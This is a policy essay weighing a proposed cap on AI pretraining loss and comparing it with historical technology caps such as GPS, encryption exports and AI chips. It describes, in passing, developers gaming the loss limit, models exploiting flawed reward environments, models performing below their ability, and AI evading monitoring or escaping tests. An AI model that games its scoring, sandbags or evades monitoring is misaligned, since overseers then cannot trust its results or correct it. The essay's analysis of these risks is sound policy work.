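OpenAI published the loss of 13 models. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range would take around three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

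The fit estimates two slopes, a starting level and the date of the break from at most 13 points, so the exact rates are uncertain. The earlier fall was also far from steady. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but nearly three years later GPT-5.2's was about the same as GPT-4's.

Some people doubt the curve itself. OpenAI says its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement. Ord also pointed out that the test consists of code, which recent models have been trained on more heavily. Ivanov's results for open models somewhat ease this last concern, because they changed little between code and other text.

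OpenAI also switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. An uncorrected switch would have hidden some of the progress made in 2024. It would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Another, less alarming explanation for the fall in loss is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied all its accumulated improvements, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use well. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that this should be the default explanation, but doesn't claim to have proved it. gw recalls that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this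 explanation is right, the loss would fall more slowly once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

A limit at 0.70 might therefore start to restrict companies within months or not for years. Figures from other developers would help settle which is more likely. Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December, and Don't Worry About the Vase has called on Google and the other developers to do the same. Even if the scales differ, each company's curve would show whether its own loss had suddenly started to fall faster.

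### Faking a worse score

A company near the limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

An inspector would notice an infinite loss, but a company could raise the loss by a smaller amount. If one token in every 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of *e*<sup>−100</sup>, the average loss rises by about 0.1. A model with a real loss of 0.66 would then score 0.76 and pass. Kaplan thinks developers could evade the limit this way with almost no downside.

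Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data. They could also train the model a little more to see whether its loss drops suddenly, which would suggest that the developer had hidden some of its ability. Deciding what counts as a trick would be harder. Some developers train models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a text. They may have good technical reasons for this, but it could raise the loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

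Davidmanheim still thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most other measures. That is probably right for accidental gaming, where a company chases a score and loses sight of what the score is meant to measure. The claim is much less convincing for deliberate sabotage, as Davidmanheim admits. Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice the worst cases and improve the rules over time. They would want "a reasonable third party" to judge compliance, but Pachocki's proposal doesn't name one.

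### What happens after pretraining

A more basic problem is that a company can improve a model a great deal without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) adds that o3, with roughly the same loss, scores 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The frontier has recently been rising by about 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's own index, and at that rate the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about 16 months of progress.

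The limit could even block the wrong model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives his example of GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic calculated these scores itself, but the public scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* rank the four models in the same order.

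Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap would slow things down. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its loss and its release date:

- At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, because of better methods after pretraining.
- The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year.
- 6.9 ÷ 13.3 is 52 per cent, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent.

If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most cut the pace of progress roughly in half. The slowdown could be smaller, because these developers were free to improve both stages, and under a cap they would move people and chips to the later one. But reinforcement learning might run into diminishing returns without better pretrained models to start from, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could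 turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

The 2026 data show the opposite mismatch, with the loss suddenly falling faster but capability scores not rising any faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Of two models that predict text equally well, one may gain far more from writing out a long chain of reasoning. METR proposed this in a note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

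Kaplan's main worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, and this behavior may carry over to other tasks. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

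That is a good reason not to cap pretraining alone, but a weaker reason to reject the idea altogether, because Pachocki wrote of loss "and other measurements", which could include overall capability. Limiting overall capability would bring back the problems of capability tests, including wide margins of error and models that perform below their ability.

### Progress that companies save up

A cap on trained models doesn't stop anyone from discovering how to train better ones. Researchers could keep testing new methods on small models whose loss stays well above the limit. Unused improvements would build up, creating an overhang that would allow a sudden jump in progress when someone lifts or breaks the limit.

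If a cap held for a year while research continued at its usual pace, a company could use everything it had learned to train a large model once the cap ended. If training took four months and the model was as good as it would have been without the cap, the company would have made 16 months of progress in four months, or four times the normal speed. Safety researchers would have had an extra year to prepare, but then much less time to react.

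If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar happened by accident in 2026. The company's pretraining stalled for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements, and then the loss fell more in a few months than in the previous three years.

Rivals could also steal the stored methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says he expects China to do this eventually and thinks the slowdown would then probably collapse. An algorithm is easier to steal than a trained model because it may fit in a few pages.

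Larsen and colleagues consider the overhang a serious concern but still think the cap would be worth having. They think an overhang makes a cap harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. The overhang may also never cause a jump, if the cap lasts or companies lift it gradually. Pachocki's version would leave a slightly smaller overhang than a cap on overall capability, since companies could keep using improvements to the later stage as they found them.

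Their preferred remedy is to limit research on pretraining methods as well as the large training runs. That would address the cause directly but would be much harder to enforce, since a researcher can test an idea on a small cluster or work it out on paper.

### Nobody knows what appears at 0.70

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of the loss. Pachocki doesn't claim to know either. He named four difficulties with his proposal, one of which Larsen and colleagues summarize as its "detachment from actionable evaluations". A loss of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model can make a virus or escape from a test environment.

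He also listed the unknown floor on loss. The loss can never reach zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, but nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach the floor, a fall of 0.01 may represent a much larger improvement, in which case evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

These are serious problems for anyone who wants to set a limit just below a particular danger. Larsen and colleagues aren't very concerned, because they want development to slow down now and don't need to use the loss to decide when. Pachocki argues similarly that if large falls in the loss bring abilities that nobody predicted, developers have a reason to stop and improve their monitoring before the next large fall.

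Pretraining loss also has an advantage over the compute thresholds now in law. More efficient training can produce a better model without crossing a compute threshold, but it still lowers the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point, though he was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure.

The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. A successor to chain-of-thought monitors could work well on current models and fail on the next one, which nobody will have trained yet. Companies that have spent billions on chips will also want to believe the new monitors work.

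### What Kaplan would add

Kaplan's stated goal is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He thinks loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he would track three other things alongside it:

- the model's overall capability once training is complete
- its ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

These are closer to the dangers, especially the last two, but they are harder to measure. Even METR's long review at Anthropic produced only a rough estimate of the speed-up. A company could dispute any of these measurements more easily than a loss calculated on a shared text.

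Kaplan's post also covers outside checks by evaluators who work inside the companies and by independent testers, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators could deter gaming. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's essays contain no equivalent. This is a large omission because Pachocki wants to bind companies that don't trust one another, but OpenAI could accept Kaplan's checks without changing the limit.

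### Slowing down in other ways

Stein-Perlman thinks limiting models by their capability is "a fundamentally bad way to do pacing", and that loss is a poor way to set such a limit. He prefers to limit the computing power used for capability research or, failing that, to delay the use of new models. Larsen and colleagues also prefer other methods, but would keep a limit on loss as part of a larger scheme.

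Limiting the share of compute that companies use for capability research would slow that research directly, whichever stage of training it concerned. A company that uses 60 per cent of its computing power to make models more capable might have to cut that to 30 per cent and use the rest for safety research or for serving customers. It would run about half as many experiments, so it would discover fewer new methods to save up. But the limit wouldn't cap total compute, so the company could get back to its old level by doubling its supply of chips. Auditors would also have to decide which experiments count as capability research. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could be safety research, capability research or both.

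This method also creates an overhang, because the company keeps its chips and can switch them all back to capability research in a day.

A deployment lag makes a company wait a set time before using a new model, including for its own research. This matters most if each model helps to build the next. Suppose a company needs six months to develop a successor with its new model's help, or twelve months with the old one's. During a three-month lag, it does only as much work as it could have done in a month and a half with the new model. The rest takes another four and a half months, so the successor takes seven and a half months instead of six.

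That is a fairly small delay for a three-month wait, and it would be even smaller if the new model were only slightly better than the old one. But the rule is easy to state, needs no agreed measure of capability, and gives testers time with a finished model before anyone relies on it. Kaplan would combine his measurements with a proposal by Amodei that also concerns the period after a company finishes training a model.

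Inspectors would have to check that nobody was using the model during the wait, even though a handful of researchers might need only a few chips to run it. The finished model would also be an overhang, since the company could start using it as soon as the wait ended, or earlier if it broke the rule.

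## What made some caps last, and do those conditions hold for AI?

No single condition explains why some caps lasted. The Pentagon controlled every GPS satellite but stopped degrading the signal after ten years. Europe's speed limit for electric bicycles has lasted more than 25 years, even though owners can defeat it with a kit. Most of the limits that survived placed little burden on lawful users. A cap on frontier AI would restrict developers' most valuable products, and AI only partly meets the other conditions that seem to have helped.

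| Limit and parameter | Purpose | Control point | Main way round | Foreign availability | Years in force | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS signal: accuracy | Deny precise guidance to enemies | Satellites | Corrections from a second receiver | Russian satellites, with European ones planned | 1990–2000 | Jamming in war zones |
| GPS receivers: speed and altitude | Slow the spread of missiles | Export licences | Receivers written in software | High for software | Decades | A limit on speed alone |
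| Satellite images: pixel width | Hide military sites | Operators' licences | Foreign images | Low, then rising | 1990s–2020 | Comparison with the market, and temporary limits |
| Satellite images of Israel: pixel width | Protect Israel | Operators' licences | Foreign images | High | Since 1996 | Still in force, but looser |
| Exported encryption: key length | Keep foreign messages readable | Export licences | Copying over the internet | High by 1999 | 1992–2000 | Reviews and reports |
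| Electric bicycles: assisted speed and power | Separate bicycles from motor vehicles | Factories and customs | Tampering kits | Imports must clear customs | Over 25 years | Still in force |
| Small drones: weight | Limit injuries from falls | Makers and owners | 249 g models, home building | High for parts | Since 2015 | Still in force, and stricter in Britain |
| Missiles and large drones: range and payload | Slow the spread of nuclear-capable weapons | Export licences | Designs just under the limit | High for drones | Since 1987 | Still in the text, but Washington no longer applies it to drones |
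| Exported computers: operations per second | Slow weapons design | Export licences | Clusters of ordinary machines | Low for fast machines | 1992–2006 | A new formula with a higher limit |
| AI chips: processing performance | Slow China's military and AI | Export licences | Smuggling and renting | Huawei, in smaller numbers | Since 2022 | Still in force, with case-by-case sales above it |

### Testing five explanations

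Regulators' control over a technology only partly explains which caps lasted. The Pentagon and NOAA had the most control, but GPS users corrected the error the Pentagon added to the signal, and NOAA's general limits on the sharpness of satellite images gave way to commercial pressure. Regulators have much less control over bicycles and small drones, which people keep at home, yet those limits remain. Weak control better explains what happened with encryption and computers, because an export licence can't stop someone from copying a program or linking ordinary machines into a cluster. Officials controlled shipments of AI chips but did not control rentals until November 2026. Control helps most when it covers every way to get the restricted performance, which it did in few of these cases.

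The record better fits the explanation that caps last when the parameter they limit is closely tied to the harm. Speed and weight directly affect injuries from bicycles and drones, and hardly anything except a missile or a rocket needs satellite navigation at 600 metres per second. All three limits are still in force. Key length and theoretical operations per second were poor guides to who would do harm, and neither limit lasted. The missile regime is harder to classify. Range and payload describe a missile's danger fairly directly, but the same limits also covered the Reaper drone, and the US government reinterpreted the rule when it wanted to sell more Reapers. The limits on satellite images also contradict the explanation, since the general limit and the one for Israel used the same parameter and only one survived.

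Cheap workarounds helped to end Selective Availability and the encryption rule, and clusters weakened the limit on computers. But the bicycle limit has survived tampering kits, the drone thresholds have survived home building, and the speed limit on GPS exports has survived software receivers. The purpose of each limit may partly explain the difference. A bicycle rule achieves most of its purpose if most riders comply, and one rider with a kit endangers only the people nearby. A rule aimed at a hostile government fails if that government finds a way round it, even if everyone else obeys.

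The number of suppliers beyond the regulator's reach mattered for drones and, by 1999, for encryption, but it explains less about satellites and computers. The United States allowed 25 cm satellite images while its companies were still ahead, and it kept raising the computer limit although the main foreign competitors had similar controls. American sellers did more than foreign ones to end those two limits. The limit on satellite images of Israel has lasted despite plenty of foreign competition because the law ties it to what competitors sell.

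Revision procedures ended caps more often than they preserved them. A good procedure keeps a limit sensible, which may require abolishing it. Selective Availability ended at its first yearly review, and 39 satellite conditions lapsed at their first expiry. Officials revised the computer limit constantly, always upwards. Nobody had to review the bicycle figures, and they haven't changed. The missile regime can change its rule only by consensus, so the text has stayed the same while the United States has stopped following part of it.

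Another explanation fits at least as well as these five. Caps tend to last when few lawful customers want more than the limit allows, or when somebody profits from the limit. Almost no civilian needs a receiver that works at missile speed, and bicycle makers defended a rule that exempts their products from registration as motor vehicles. By contrast, exporters of software, satellite images and computers lost sales and lobbied against the limits for years.

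These cases don't prove that any of the five conditions made a cap last. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and there are only ten cases, most of them American. The cases also aren't independent, since the same departments ran several of them under the same export laws, often in the same decade. Limits that nobody fought over may have left fewer records, which would make caps look more fragile than they are.

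### What counts as failure

A cap meant only to delay something can succeed even if it eventually ends. Intelligence officials expected the encryption limit only to cause a delay, and it did. The Pentagon used the last years of Selective Availability to prepare other ways of denying GPS to an enemy. The success of such a cap depends on whether the delay did more good than harm and whether anyone used the time, not on how long the cap lasted. A cap can also fail while still in force, as the missile rule largely has for drones.

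Pachocki's shared limit on pretraining loss is explicitly temporary, so a fair test would be whether developers improved their monitoring of AI during the delay enough to cope with the faster progress that might follow. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He sees more promise in pacing, which would let governments choose how fast development goes, but warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice. Without a definition, its supporters could call almost any delay a success.

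### Applying the conditions to AI

AI has some good control points, since only a few companies train frontier models and they need huge data centres to do it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. Chip supply is more concentrated still. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, judged in April that China could not yet build advanced chips at scale. But it names Japan and the Netherlands as producers of key chipmaking equipment, so part of the control belongs to their governments. A bill that FDD describes would give those allies 150 days to show progress on tightening their export rules before the Commerce Department stepped in.

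Regulators have less control over an AI model once training ends, because no government can recall copied weights. An AI cap therefore has to work before the weights leave the developer's servers. The Pentagon, by contrast, could have turned Selective Availability (its deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals) back on the day after ending it.

No AI parameter is both close to the harm and easy to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that a useful threshold must compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Training compute and pretraining loss are easy to measure, while capability tests come closer to the harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, so a rule about one model's characteristics can miss part of what makes the system capable.

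Training the very best model from scratch is still expensive. But training is becoming perhaps six times more efficient each year, so any model a cap forbids will soon cost much less to build. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects many more companies to produce frontier models if large-scale pretraining stops driving progress. Regulators could then no longer count on developers being few or their data centres being easy to spot.

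People who want AI to slow down disagree most about foreign suppliers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours speed limits but rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks fail.

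Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil from and worse methods to steal. If so, AI differs from drones and satellites, whose foreign makers didn't depend on copying the latest American product. The argument is plausible for the best models, but less plausible for the many models that Chinese developers could build with methods they already have. A cap that both countries accepted would need inspections in both, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

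Officials would have to revise an AI limit quickly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that passing a law is generally harder than changing an agency's rule. California wrote 10<sup>26</sup> operations into a statute, while the European Commission can itself amend the EU's figure. Even a yearly review may be too slow if models' time horizons grow tenfold in a year.

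Of the conditions that made caps last, AI seems furthest from meeting the one that lawful users lose little, because customers nearly always want the better model. Yet some of the people whom a cap would burden are asking for limits. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The closest precedent among the ten cases is the bicycle makers, who were defending a market rather than giving one up.

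### A cap on the leaders

The old export and release caps usually did not apply to the government's own systems. The armed forces had the precise GPS signal, and the NSA's limit on exported keys did not weaken the ciphers that protected American secrets. Officials could therefore set strict limits without giving up the capability themselves.

A limit on frontier training would restrict the leading companies first, so governments that rely on those companies for defence would be limiting their own future supply of models. Exempting models built for the government would undermine the cap, because developers could lose control of a military model as easily as a commercial one.

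*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of its models. The treaty has 191 members, most of which promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. It also recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which were not required to give up their arsenals at once. A cap on frontier AI would have to start with the equivalent of those five. But they are few, they know who their rivals are, and each would gain something from a limit that also held the others back.

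### Limits tied to what is already available

The American limit on images of Israel follows the foreign market, and two proposals would do something similar for AI chips. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged the Commerce Department to replace limits set relative to the best American chip with a "rolling technical threshold". The committee's chairman later introduced a bill to do this, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026). The bill would allow exports of chips up to 110 per cent as powerful as those China already makes in quantity, where "in quantity" could mean enough to meet a quarter of China's annual demand.

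Huawei's 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500. If it met the quantity test, the ceiling would be about 13,700, and Nvidia's H200, at 15,800, would be too powerful to export. The proposed limit is therefore stricter than current policy. A weakness is that American officials would have to estimate a rival's factory output, and the rival could influence the estimate by hiding or exaggerating production. The threshold would also rise whenever Chinese chips improved, whether or not China had become less dangerous.

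The AI Diffusion Rule applied the same idea to models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but exempted any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If the most advanced published model had taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, companies would not have needed a licence to export unpublished models trained with fewer.

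The exemption was flawed because it depended on the compute used to train published models rather than on their capability. An inefficiently trained published model could have exempted closed models that were much more capable, while an efficient one such as DeepSeek's V3 would have exempted none, however capable it was.

### Thresholds relative to the frontier

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those figures may be too high, given how little compute Anthropic says it used for most of its 2026 models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies that can't afford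 to comply.

Defining the frontier relative to the best current models would keep the number of frontier models small. The EU AI Act partly does this, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly counts a model as frontier only if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A relative rule can also use compute. Forecasters extrapolating from past trends expected about 14 to 16 models at any time to have used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run, while they expected the number above any fixed threshold to keep growing.

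These definitions suit triggers meant for the leading developers, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a model could do. A model that could help someone make a virus is just as dangerous when it is 13 months behind the frontier. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition also leaves out specialised models with dangerous abilities but poor general scores, and that a slowdown in progress would change how many systems it covers. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

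A relative threshold also makes a poor cap, because the leading companies raise it themselves. Suppose a rule let each new model score at most 10 per cent above the best existing one on some scale. After ten releases the best score could be 2.6 times as high, and the rule would let a company make all ten in a single year. It would also need a minimum time between steps.

A fixed limit can sit above, at or below the frontier, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a drawback in each. If the limit is above the frontier, models may gain abilities that nobody predicted. If it is at the frontier, models there may already be dangerous. A limit below the frontier is the most cautious but may burden harmless developers.

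### Expiry dates

NOAA's temporary limits lapse unless a cabinet secretary asks to keep them. The closest AI equivalent is the short training pause that Lifland and colleagues propose, to last until the government has rules that let training resume. A law could end such a pause on a fixed date unless officials renewed it, so it wouldn't continue just because nobody acted to end it.

Automatic expiry is riskier for AI than for satellites, though. Officials have already seen images from a satellite when its limit lapses, so they know roughly what customers will get, but the end of a training limit may lead companies to start building models that nobody has tested, using methods they saved up during the pause. A safer design would set an expiry date but keep the old limit in force until an agency sets a new one. The agency may then do nothing, as happened for years with the 2-metre limit on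 images of Israel.

Brundage and colleagues would have evidence expire instead. An auditor would state the assumptions behind a finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important one stopped being true, for example because the developer had changed the model. That would work with either a cap or a trigger, but auditors would need continuous access to notice such changes.

### Starting from a stated harm

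The American drone task force started with an injury energy and calculated a weight from it. Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, in which outside assessors would enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The figure is only an example, but the unit of time matters, because a steady risk of 1 per cent a month compounds to 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or 11.4 per cent a year.

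This approach would give companies a reason to choose a safer but less efficient method, which a limit on compute might discourage. But the risk is hard to estimate. The drone task force had a formula for falling objects and still relied on doubtful injury data from a study of nuclear war. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI. Lifland and colleagues call this approach the ideal system if done well, but admit that subjective assessments leave more room for government malice or incompetence. By December, Lifland preferred to limit the computing power companies use for AI research.

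### Several parameters at once

Regulators closed an obvious gap in the export rules by adding chip density to processing performance. Lifland and colleagues would require AI developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to two uses, for example 70 per cent to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so auditors wouldn't need to decide which experiments were really about safety. Officials would also measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was still too fast.

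This cleverly avoids a hard problem of definition, but like any limit on a share rather than an amount, it would let capability research grow with a company's supply of chips.

Extra parameters also have to be worth measuring. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that user numbers and spending track a model's performance even less closely than training compute does. Extra parameters also make laws harder to keep consistent. New York's RAISE Act originally included a minimum computing cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, but legislators removed both provisions in March 2026 to match California's wording, according to Maldonado.

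### Control by use or place

Shutter control let the US government restrict pictures of one area without making every picture worse. A version for AI could confine large training runs to approved data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes chips that work only in fixed groups or need a renewable licence to keep running, though it says that not all of the hardware is ready. Another version would control who may use a capability, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* does with its tiers of access. Companies would then have to check who was using each account, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that rules on use can deter adoption by raising costs for users.

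The most developed proposal restricts how AI companies use their own models. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimates that applying the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Both estimates are very uncertain.

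Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If six more generations of models come before AI reaches a critical level, as he assumes, the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland and colleagues had suggested about nine months for each model. Someone could steal the finished model however long the wait is.

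Breaches would also be harder to spot than with satellites, because a forbidden image may well appear in a newspaper, while early use of a model leaves evidence only in the company's own logs.
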